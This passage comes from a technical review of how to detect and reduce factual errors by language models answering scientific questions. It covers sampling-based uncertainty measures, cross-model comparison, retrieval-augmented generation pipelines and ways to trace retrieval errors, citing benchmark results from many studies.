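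These figures do not combine into a single estimate. The two studies by Simhi and colleagues exclude errors caused by missing knowledge or by misconceptions in the training data, which may be the main sources of consistent error in science. Pawar and colleagues' upper figure comes from a set whose clusters grouped different answers together.

Most of the evidence that stronger models repeat a larger share of their wrong answers consistently comes from comparing model sizes within one generation. Among more recent models, this share varies widely. Kalai and colleagues' two-sample check caught most of GPT-5's errors but missed most of Claude Opus 4.5's.

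Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option, but for six of them the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. An expert should therefore check the reference answer before counting a nearly unanimous answer as an error.

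### High uncertainty without an error

Sampling also fails in the other direction, because answers can vary when none of them is wrong. Tomov and colleagues contrast two medical questions. Someone with type 1 diabetes lacks one hormone, insulin, but someone with type 2 diabetes might take metformin, a sulfonylurea or a DPP-4 inhibitor. Researchers call the spread among valid answers aleatoric uncertainty, and the part that comes from the model's own lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. If p* is the true distribution over answers and p the model's, then

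−Σ p* ln p = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the total uncertainty. H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, and KL(p* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution p departs from it. Only the divergence reflects a fault in the model. Semantic entropy estimates H(p), the spread of the model's answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of p alone can separate the two terms.

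One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct, and they appear about equally often in Wikipedia. A model that gave the three answers in the same proportions would have a semantic entropy of 1.1 nats without making any error. This is higher than the 0.90 nats of the model that alternated between KRAS mutations.

Tomov and colleagues used such counts to estimate p* for about 3,000 questions from two existing sets, AmbigQA and MAQA. They tested how often each measure gave the higher score to whichever of two questions the model departed further from p* on. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

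| Measure | TriviaQA (one answer) | AmbigQA (often several) | MAQA (often several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Internal-state classifiers | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.56–0.65 |

How often Wikipedia mentions an answer is a doubtful standard for medicine, where any suitable drug may be a correct answer. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoided this problem by accepting any valid answer. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one made vague by removing a key detail. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1. They used each measure to choose which answers to withhold, and scored it by the share of a perfect ranking's benefit that it achieved.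 Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on single-answer questions and 0.43 on those with several answers. Stated confidence fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.26.

When questions were vague, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered it, with lower uncertainty than on questions they got wrong. For example, "What is the half-life of radioactive iodine?" has no single answer, because the half-life is about 8 days for iodine-131 and 59 days for iodine-125. A model that always assumes iodine-131 will give the same answer ten times, and a user who meant iodine-125 will get the wrong answer every time. So although entropy tends to rise when a question has several valid answers, it can stay low when the question leaves out a detail.

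If a question is vague, the system should ask the user what they meant. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to estimate how ambiguous a medical question is before the model answers, which would let a system ask for clarification first.

Open scientific disputes probably produce both high and zero entropy, although neither set of questions was designed to test them. If half the trials of a supplement find a benefit and half do not, a model that reflects this split will have high entropy even though its answers are not errors. Another model may always give the same side and have zero entropy. Asking for the state of the evidence is better than asking for a verdict, because the samples can then agree that "trials disagree".

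### Answers grouped wrongly

Clustering errors can look like either problem. If the program splits one meaning into several clusters, a right answer looks uncertain. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the two-way rule put them in different clusters. The reference answer was 1998. Entropy over wordings, usually the weaker measure, classified the answer correctly.

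If the program puts answers with different meanings in one cluster, a confabulation looks like a consistent error. For example, the correct answer to one of Pawar and colleagues' questions is 15 December 2022, but a model answered 15 December 2021. Two such dates have almost the same embedding. Their set of financial summaries deliberately includes similar company names and figures that are close in value. On this set, 99% of the wrong answers came from questions whose samples formed one cluster.

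The same mistakes are likely with scientific quantities, although these examples come from general knowledge and finance. "0.5 mg" and "500 micrograms" are the same dose in different units, while "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by one character and a factor of ten. A program can avoid many of these mistakes by extracting each number, converting it to a standard unit and comparing it within a tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the question. One year may be acceptable for the date a drug was approved, but not for the date a patient last took it. For genes and mutations, the program can match each name against a list of official names and synonyms.

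### Rephrasing the question

Farquhar and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the question as well as the random seed. The first study by Simhi and colleagues gives some idea of which errors this could catch. The researchers chose questions that the model answers correctly when asked plainly, so every error in the study disappears with the plain wording. For this kind of error, asking the question a second way can reveal a mistake that does not show up in ten samples of the first wording.

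The second wording has to differ enough from the first. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors in the school-project context with those in a context where two students prepare for a test. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, 27% of the high-certainty errors found in either context were found in both, compared with under 4% for random selections of errors. If both contexts had the same number of high-certainty errors, about 43% of those in one were also high-certainty errors in the other.

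These numbers do not come from a test of rephrasing as a detector, and they exclude misconceptions, which a model should repeat under any wording. Kim and colleagues found questions that a model got wrong under every rephrasing they tried. Rephrasing is still worth using because it adds little computation. A system that already draws ten samples can draw two from each of five wordings. An expert should check that the wordings mean the same thing.

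### Signals from inside the model

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors separately on consistent and inconsistent errors, mixing each type with correct answers. The table gives the mean AUROC on SciQ for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.74 |
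| P(True) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Internal-state classifier, trained on trivia | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Internal-state classifier, trained on SciQ | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance on consistent errors, as expected from the ceiling argument. The classifiers did much better, probably because they learn from labelled errors instead of relying on agreement. They performed almost as well when trained on trivia questions instead of science questions. But they were still clearly worse at finding consistent errors than at finding other errors.

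Training a classifier specifically on confident errors helps only a little. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that general methods for reducing errors looked good on average but failed disproportionately on confident errors. A classifier trained on these errors did 1% to 5% better than existing methods.

A possible alternative is to combine several measures from one model, since they flag different questions. Chen and colleagues compared the tenth of questions that each measure rated most uncertain, using Qwen2.5-32B on the science set QASC. Semantic entropy and P(True) had only about 15% of these questions in common, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This overlap alone doesn't show whether the measures catch different errors or at least one of them is mostly noise.

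### Comparing different models

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. They therefore passed the first model's answer through a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's internal state. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. This takes one pass through the second model, which doesn't generate any text.

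Much of the gain may come from using a better model rather than a different one. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the first classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.825 on consistent errors. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.879, but the classifier on the Llama model alone scored 0.874. If the larger model is available, it might be simpler to have it answer the question. Using a different model does help somewhat, though. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the score to 0.845, even though the classifier on that model alone was slightly worse than the original.

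When only text is available, a program can compare the models' answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, subtract the similarity between different models' answers from the similarity among one model's answers. If a model's samples have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but 0.60 to other models' answers, the gap is 0.35. They add this gap to the usual uncertainty from sampling. They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers and found that when one model's samples agreed, disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers than on correct ones. The combined score ranked answers better than sampling uncertainty alone.

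This method can also fail when a question has several valid answers. In Tomov and colleagues' test, disagreement among three models was an excellent signal on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA. If three models are asked to name something a fire needs, one may answer heat, another fuel and the third oxygen, so they disagree completely even though all are correct.

According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer. In the paper's largest dataset, which covers 349 models, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for those with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so checking one model's answer against another's may become less useful as models improve.

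In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They compared 38 models by compressing their written answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If two texts share many patterns, a compression program needs little extra space to store the second after the first. They adjusted for the mix of characters in each text, then measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Comparing the same texts by meaning showed almost no such difference. The correlation was modest, and it was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Even very different models agreed on wrong answers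 more often than chance would predict.

The benefit of checking answers against a second model depends on how many of the first model's errors it repeats. In the earlier example, the strictest threshold left 64 right answers and 8 consistent errors. Suppose a second model agrees with 90% of the right answers. If it repeats 10% of the errors, requiring agreement cuts the error rate from 11% to 1.4%. If it repeats 40%, the error rate falls only to 5.3%. Tan and colleagues' figure of 9.6% is for one pair of models, the second much larger than the first, so developers should measure the overlap for the models they plan to use.

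### Checking outside sources

Comparing models' answers cannot reveal a misconception that every available model has learned, but a reliable outside source can. Chen and colleagues recommend breaking answers into single facts and checking each against outside evidence, though they did not measure how well this works. Ackermann and Emanuilov's success with an external checker depended on having a structured store of facts.

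Farquhar and colleagues suggest using semantic entropy to decide which answers need support from a search. This reduces the number of searches, but a system that searches only when entropy is high will never check the wrong answers it repeats consistently, because their entropy is low. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the system should also look up answers on which all the samples agree. The source must also be correct, since a model given a wrong passage may repeat the error in every sample.

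## Adding retrieval from the scientific literature

A system can search the literature first and give the model what it finds, instead of checking the model's answer against an outside source afterwards. Lewis and colleagues introduced this method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in 2020. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original design as a language model joined to a searchable store of documents. A developer can add a new paper to the store at any time without changing what the model learned in training.

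### From papers to passages

A retrieval system can find only what its collection contains. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) presents a retrieval system built on Europe PMC, an open search engine for the life sciences. According to the paper, Europe PMC has 40.7 million abstracts but only 11.9 million full-text articles. Abstracts are short and easy to obtain, and they usually give a paper's main result, but they leave out most doses, controls and intermediate findings. Paywalls keep the full text of many papers out of open collections.

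Some results are not in any collection. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, point out that the literature on inertial confinement fusion, which compresses fuel capsules with lasers, favours successful experiments. Failed experiments may leave little or no record.

The program next splits each paper into passages, because whole papers would take up too much of the model's input. Neighbouring passages usually overlap slightly, so that a sentence at the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. *KnowRAG* (Moutaoukkil, El Mezouary and Boumalek, 2026) split ten papers into passages of 1,000 tokens with an overlap of 30. It used GPT-4 to write four sets of questions from the papers, then checked how often the answer was still available after splitting, which ranged from 18% to 86% across the sets. The lowest figure is hard to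 believe, since the system answered half of that set correctly, compared with 29% without retrieval. The check is still worth copying, because no search can recover an answer that splitting has broken up.

Tables are especially vulnerable to parsing errors, since a number means little without its column heading and unit. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested a better document parser and larger passages in PaperQA2, their system for searching the literature. Neither change made a significant difference on questions whose answers usually lay in one passage of body text, but they found good parsing crucial for extracting data from tables. Many systems also skip figures and supplementary files, so it is worth checking where the answers in a field tend to be.

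### Searching and reranking

A keyword index records which words each passage contains. The usual scoring rule, BM25, adds up a value for every word in the question:

weight × f(k + 1) / [f + k(1 − b + b × L/A)]

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average passage length. Rare words have higher weights. Nourbakhsh and colleagues set k to 0.9 and b to 0.4. With these values, one mention of a word in a passage of average length adds the word's weight to the score, and ten mentions add only 1.74 times that weight.

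Keyword search easily separates G12C from G12D, but it misses synonyms. Early papers on sotorasib use the name AMG 510, so a search for "sotorasib" will not find a paper that uses only the older name. Such cases are common in biology, including gene and protein names, such as TP53 and its protein p53, and abbreviations, such as "ALS" for "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis".

An embedding index handles synonyms better. The program computes an embedding for every passage in advance, then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. But it can confuse names that differ by one character, as can happen in clustering. Embeddings also take up a lot of space. *EMBL AI Librarian* gives the size of the store used by OpenScholar, a system for writing literature reviews, as about 744 gigabytes.

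Many systems use both indexes and merge the two ranked lists. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each passage a score of

1/(60 + rank in the keyword list) + 1/(60 + rank in the embedding list)

A passage ranked third in one list and fifth in the other scores 0.031. One ranked first in one list but absent from the other scores 0.016, so the rule favours passages that both methods find. *SciRet* (2026) compared the methods on samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 papers from CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research, and found the combination more robust than either index alone.

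A language model can also make up for the limits of keyword search by writing several queries. The EMBL system writes up to seven for each question, using different names for the same gene or disease and restricting some queries to fields such as organism or chemical. It sends them to Europe PMC's search engine, so it needs no index of its own. Its developers cite two other studies from 2026 in which keyword search directed by a capable model matched or beat embedding-based search on scientific benchmarks.

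The first search has to be fast, so it compares the question with passages that the program has already indexed. A reranker then reads each of the best candidates together with the question, which is slower but more precise. Late interaction, a compromise between the two, stores an embedding for every token in a passage and compares these with the question's tokens. *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026), a comparison of retrieval strategies for scientific questions, credits these two techniques with most of the improvement. However, a reranker trained on web searches lowered precision in *SciRet*'s tests, so developers should check that an off-the-shelf reranker helps in their field.

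PaperQA2 uses a general language model as its reranker. The model scores each passage for relevance and summarises what it contributes to the question, and only the summaries go into the final prompt. Removing this step significantly lowered accuracy, and using a weak model for the step, such as GPT-3.5, lowered it even more. Accuracy rose as the number of passages considered went from 1 to 10, with little further gain up to 30.

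### Answering from the passages

The final prompt contains the question, the selected passages with their labels, and instructions. PaperQA2 instructs the model to answer from the passages, cite the supporting passages by label after each sentence, and reply with a set phrase if the passages are insufficient.

The best number of passages is hard to predict. Skarlinski and colleagues compared 5 to 15 passages, measuring accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision, the share of the answers given that were correct. Accuracy was highest with 5 passages and precision was highest with 15. They had expected extra passages to raise accuracy, by making it more likely that the right one was included, and to lower precision, by adding distractions.

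### Searching more than once

A researcher who finds nothing useful tries other search terms. PaperQA2 can do the same, because a language model chooses what to do next from four tools:

- Paper search turns the question into keywords and fetches candidate papers.
- Gather evidence ranks and summarises passages from those papers.
- Citation traversal adds papers that cite the useful ones or that the useful ones cite.
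- Generate answer writes a reply from the best summaries, after which the model can accept it or continue searching.

A version that ran the search, evidence and answer steps once in a fixed order had significantly lower accuracy. But the most accurate runs averaged only 1.26 searches per question, so most of the benefit probably came from a minority of questions. Citation traversal significantly increased the chance of finding the right paper, but its effect on accuracy was too small to be sure of.

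Repeated search can use a lot of computation. Radha and colleagues compared two research agents, URSA and Open Deep Research, as sources of evidence for the same model. Open Deep Research was about twice as fast but used about 3.4 times as many tokens, and the scores did not differ significantly.

### Which errors retrieval can reach

Much of science consists of one-off facts that models tend to guess. A protein's half-life in a particular cell line may appear in only one paper, and the training data will not include it if that paper came out after training. With the right passage in the prompt, the model only has to extract the answer. Retrieval can also correct a misconception that the model repeats every time.

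A cited passage also makes the answer easier to check, since a reader can open the paper instead of searching for one. If the search finds no relevant passage, the system has a reason to abstain that does not depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

The effect of retrieval on how many questions a model attempts varies by model. *EMBL AI Librarian* tested two models on four sets of laboratory tasks involving databases, DNA sequences, cloning and protocols. With retrieval, GPT-4o attempted fewer questions, and its wrong answers, calculated from the published averages, fell from 35% of questions to about 30%. GPT-5.4 attempted more, and its right answers rose from 50.5% to 54.6% while its wrong answers rose from about 35% to 38%. The comparison is approximate because the runs with retrieval used only the four-fifths of the questions that are public.

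Retrieval cannot correct other kinds of error. A model that converts micrograms to milligrams the wrong way round will still do so when given the right paper. Searching the literature cannot establish which isotope a user meant by "radioactive iodine", and if a paper makes a false claim, the model may repeat the claim and cite the paper. Retrieving papers also helps little when the answer is in a database record. On the database questions in the EMBL test, both models were slightly less accurate with retrieval.

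### When retrieval raises accuracy

Let r be the share of questions for which the system finds sufficient passages, a₁ its accuracy on those questions and a₂ its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₂

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly closed-book. With retrieval, it answers 95% correctly when the passages are sufficient and 40% when they are not. If the passages are sufficient for 80% of questions (r = 0.8), accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 84%. If r is 0.5, accuracy falls to 67.5%, which is worse than no retrieval. Accuracy with insufficient passages, a₂, can be well below 70% because questions with hard-to-find answers tend to be hard in other ways too, and because poor passages can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly.

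Retrieval breaks even when

r = (closed-book accuracy − a₂) / (a₁ − a₂)

In this example, that is 0.30/0.55, or about 55%. If the model gets 90% right closed-book and a₂ stays at 40%, the system must find sufficient passages for 91% of questions. If the model can answer almost no questions closed-book, nearly any retrieval helps.

Each stage of the pipeline can reduce r. If the collection contains the answer to 90% of questions, the search finds it for 85% of those, and the reranker keeps it for 95% of the questions where the search found it, r is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 73%.

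The equation counts an abstention as a failure, so it can make retrieval look worse than it is. When r is 0.5, the system lacks sufficient passages and fails on 30% of all questions. Suppose it abstains on 25% and gives a wrong answer to the other 5%. With the 2.5% it gets wrong despite having good passages, its wrong answers total 7.5%. The closed-book model, if it always answers, gets 30% wrong. Retrieval therefore lowers accuracy by 2.5 points but reduces wrong answers by three quarters.

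### Facts found in a single paper

PaperQA2 provided the best-known early evidence. Skarlinski and colleagues built LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice biology questions about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer had to be in the body of a paper, not the abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. Nine annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them answered subsets of the questions. They had about a week and full internet access, and were paid for correct answers.

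| | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66.0% | 85.2% |
| Human annotators | 67.7% | 73.8% |

PaperQA2 and the annotators had about the same accuracy, but PaperQA2 declined to answer more often. Based on these averages, PaperQA2 answered about 11% of the questions incorrectly, compared with about 24% for the annotators. Every retrieval system in the study except Elicit, a commercial research assistant, beat leading models without retrieval on both measures.

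Later work used PaperQA2 mainly as a tool for other models. *Aviary* (2024) turned it into an environment for training agents. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gave several models a version containing every paper needed for LitQA2, which raised their scores greatly. A complete library removes one of the main causes of a low r, so the result shows what models can do when no needed paper is missing.

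The clearest test of a stronger model is in *EMBL AI Librarian*. Its developers removed the answer options from LitQA2 and kept the 91 questions whose source paper was available in full. The same model, GPT-5.4, answered under three conditions:

| Source of evidence | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Web search | 70.3% | 22.0% | 7.7% |
| Europe PMC, through the EMBL system | 78.9% | 16.7% | 4.4% |

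Most of the gain came from having any search at all. The specialised system's advantage over web search was about eight questions. The selection excluded questions that depend on paywalled papers, and on those the advantage would probably shrink or disappear.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on LitQA3, a successor with 168 questions and no answer options. Tools, mainly web search and code, again helped substantially, both on LitQA3 and on questions about patents and clinical trials. The models did much worse when the answer was in a figure, a supplementary file or a specialised database. They read figures well when given the image, but often failed when they had to find the paper and the figure first.

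A study in cosmology found gains of similar size. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery in Astrophysics* (Xu, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) tested nine configurations on CosmoPaperQA, a set of 105 questions about five influential papers. One cosmologist graded all 945 answers as right or wrong. The best configuration, which combined GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's file search, got 91.4% right.

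That figure does not measure the gain from retrieval, because GPT-4.1 never answered without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and its accuracy was 16.2% closed-book and between 84.8% and 86.7% in three configurations with retrieval. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because the closed-book prompt limited answers to two sentences, while an answer counted as wrong if it left out any core concept. A version of PaperQA2 with a similar limit and fewer passages scored 73.3%, compared with 81.9% for the standard version. The limit may therefore have lowered the closed-book score, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole gap of at least 68.6 points.

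The task was also easier than a real search because the collection contained only five papers, and many questions named the paper they came from. The best system led the weakest of the three Gemini configurations by seven answers out of 105.

Xu and colleagues conclude that web search is inadequate for expert questions, because Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, scored only 17.1%. But GPT-5.4's score of 70% on LitQA2 with web search suggests that the problem was Perplexity or its prompt, which limited the length of answers. Xu and colleagues also suspect that PaperQA2's summaries lose specific facts, although Skarlinski and colleagues found that summaries helped. Both could be right, because summarising filters out irrelevant material, which is more useful when searching a large literature than when reading five papers.

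### Literature reviews and invented references

OpenScholar, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, answers broad questions that need evidence from many papers. *Nature* published the work in February 2026. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the system combines a model trained for scientific synthesis with a full-text index of 45 million open-access papers. The team also built ScholarQABench, a benchmark of such questions across several fields, and later developed DR Tulu, a successor to OpenScholar that searches in several steps.

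Retrieval had its largest effect on invented references. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that GPT-4o and other models without retrieval gave false citations in 78% to 90% of cases. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, according to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*. Much of this difference comes from the design, since a model that chooses its citations from retrieved passages is unlikely to invent a paper. It can still cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not support.

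The difference in correctness was much smaller. Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, gives OpenScholar an advantage of 6.1% over GPT-4o and 5.5% over PaperQA2. The systems use different models as well as different methods, so these figures do not isolate the effect of retrieval.

Sixteen experts with PhD-level knowledge compared the systems' answers with human-written answers. They preferred OpenScholar's answers in about 50% to 70% of cases, depending on the version, and GPT-4o's in 31%. Length may explain some of this preference. Answers from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the human answers, and the experts valued the extra breadth and detail.

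Later results on ScholarQABench show how much the model and the search each contribute. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports citation F1, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where R is the share of statements with adequate support and P is the share of citations that are relevant and needed.

| System | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar, 70-billion-parameter model | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| GLM-5 with keyword search of OpenScholar's papers | 67.0 | 68.5 |
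| GLM-5 with the EMBL system | 73.8 | 79.4 |

GLM-5, which is about ten times larger than OpenScholar, scored higher with plain keyword search over the same papers. The EMBL system scored higher still, but it changed both the collection and the search method. All three systems used retrieval, so the table has no baseline without it.

### Questions that strong models can already answer

The large gains above come from questions that test designers chose because models would not be able to answer them without retrieval. Radha and colleagues instead used 250 questions on fusion physics written by experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ranging from qualitative explanations to derivations and calculations. Three language models graded the answers from 0 to 100, with the identity of the answering model hidden. Retrieval raised the score of Gemma 4, a smaller open model, from 34.7 to between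 48.5 and 49.4. GPT-5.4's score rose from 63.2 to between 63.9 and 64.5, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

GPT-5.4 gained 61 points on LitQA2 and about one on fusion physics. The fusion questions cover established knowledge that a strong model has largely learned, and many of its remaining errors probably come from misapplying that knowledge. Numerical questions were the hardest type for every model tested, and the graders found serious physics errors in 58% to 71% of the answers to them, depending on the model.

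Medical exam questions resemble the fusion questions in this respect. Xiong and colleagues had earlier reported that retrieval improved accuracy on medical questions by up to 18%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues later tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten question sets, with and without retrieval, using four search methods and four collections. Retrieval usually raised accuracy by no more than one or two points, and it often lowered the accuracy of smaller models.

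| Model | Questions | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (*EMBL AI Librarian*) | details from single biology papers | 17.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Xu and colleagues) | details from five cosmology papers | 16.2% | 84.8–86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (*EMBL AI Librarian*) | laboratory tasks | 50.5% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 4 (Radha and colleagues) | fusion physics, score out of 100 | 34.7 | 48.5–49.4 |
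| GPT-5.4 (Radha and colleagues) | fusion physics, score out of 100 | 63.2 | 63.9–64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) | medical multiple choice | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Nourbakhsh and colleagues) | medical multiple choice | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% |

The ranges in the last two rows cover the four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, patients' questions with doctors' replies, and Yahoo Answers. The larger Llama model did about as well with Yahoo Answers as with PubMed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the models' weak use of evidence, not the quality of the search. A low r could also explain the result, because exam questions often describe a patient and ask for the best next step, and there may be no single passage in any of the collections that contains the answer.

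The study's results on open-ended questions are harder to interpret because its main measure was ROUGE-L, the unreliable word-overlap score. The biggest gain was on BioASQ, a set of questions that experts write from PubMed papers. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was given PubMed abstracts, its score rose from 21.7 to 27.4.

Strong models therefore still gain a lot from retrieval when the answer is a detail from a particular paper, but little when the question tests general knowledge of a field. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may recall more of the literature, but they still require retrieval for results published after their training.

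A developer can measure the effect of retrieval by running the same model with and without it on the same few hundred local questions, keeping the length limits and the option to abstain the same. If an expert also marks whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer each question, the developer can measure r, a₁ and a₂ directly and decide whether to work on the search or the model. If r is low, improving the collection or search will help more than improving the model.

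## Diagnosing errors that retrieval leaves or adds

A retrieval system can give a wrong answer because the collection lacks the right paper, the search misses it, the retrieved passages cover the topic without containing the answer, or the model misreads a good passage. Users may not be able to tell these errors apart, but they have different remedies.

### Tracing an error to its stage

To diagnose a wrong answer, an expert first finds a passage that answers the question correctly. The developer then works through the pipeline:

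1. Look up the paper in the collection by its identifier. If it is absent, no change to the search will help.
2. Search the stored text for the key sentence or number. If the paper is there but the sentence is not, the parser lost it or the splitter cut it in two.
3. Find the passage's rank before and after reranking. A passage that falls from 8th to 30th points to the reranker, and one that starts at 200th points to the search.
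4. Put the passage in the prompt by hand, without any others, and ask again several times. If the answers are still wrong, the model is misreading the passage or reasoning badly from it.
5. Add the original passages back. If the answer becomes wrong again, remove them one at a time to find the one responsible.
6. Ask the question closed-book. If the model now answers correctly, retrieval added the error.

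The fourth test is worth running even if an earlier test finds a fault, because a model that misreads the passage will still give wrong answers after the search improves.

A language model can sort some errors by their source. Moutaoukkil and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each wrong answer with the reference passage and attribute the error to the collection, the search or the answering model. GPT-4 attributed only 4% of errors to the answering model. That share applies to one small system, which had already lost many of the answers when it split the text.

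### Relevant passages that lack the answer

A passage can match a question closely without answering it. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error was numbered after. A passage explaining what the error means is highly relevant, but it does not name the laboratory.

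This example comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which defines passages as sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definitive answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient. Judging sufficiency does not require knowing the right answer, so a system can check it before replying. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 107 of 115 difficult cases (93%), compared with 81% for a simple search for the reference answer's words.

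The researchers also had several models answer those 115 questions:

| Model | Sufficient passages: right | wrong | no answer | Insufficient passages: right | wrong | no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
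| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Better retrieval cannot remove the errors that models make when the retrieved passages already contain enough information to answer the question. When the passages did not contain enough, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered half the questions, and about four in five of those answers were wrong.

Retrieved passages that are on topic but lack the answer can be worse than none. A closed-book model asked for a drug's half-life in children may abstain. If the search returns the half-life in adults, the model may give that figure instead, because it is plausible and the prompt tells the model to use the passages. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence. In one comparison, retrieval cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstentions from 100% of questions to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%.

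Retrieval should let a model answer more questions, so fewer abstentions are not in themselves a fault. The rate of wrong answers is more informative. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. This comparison probably overstates the harm, because the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those with insufficient passages, which may be harder.

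In a test on newer models, retrieval had the opposite effect on abstention. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used 300 unanswerable questions built from the Minecraft wiki, whose pages have dated histories. The questions were about features documented after the collection's cut-off date, so the search could return only passages about older features. Across 27 models, some run both with and without reasoning, correct abstention averaged 17.1% closed-book and 56.4% with five retrieved passages.

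The two findings are compatible. Closed-book models in the Minecraft test rarely admitted ignorance, so passages that visibly lacked the item gave them a reason to do so. Gemini 1.5 Pro was already abstaining, so passages could only reduce its abstentions. Related passages therefore do the most harm to a model that would otherwise abstain. Even with passages, models in the Minecraft test failed to abstain correctly on 44% of the unanswerable questions, and neither larger nor more recent models did significantly better.

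In some of those failures, the model wrongly answered that something did not exist. For example, the older wiki pages did not mention copper horse armour, so one model answered that there was no such item. A medical system that retrieves from an old collection could give a doctor the same wrong answer about a newly approved drug. Stating the collection's date in the prompt might prevent this, but Thakur and colleagues did not test it.

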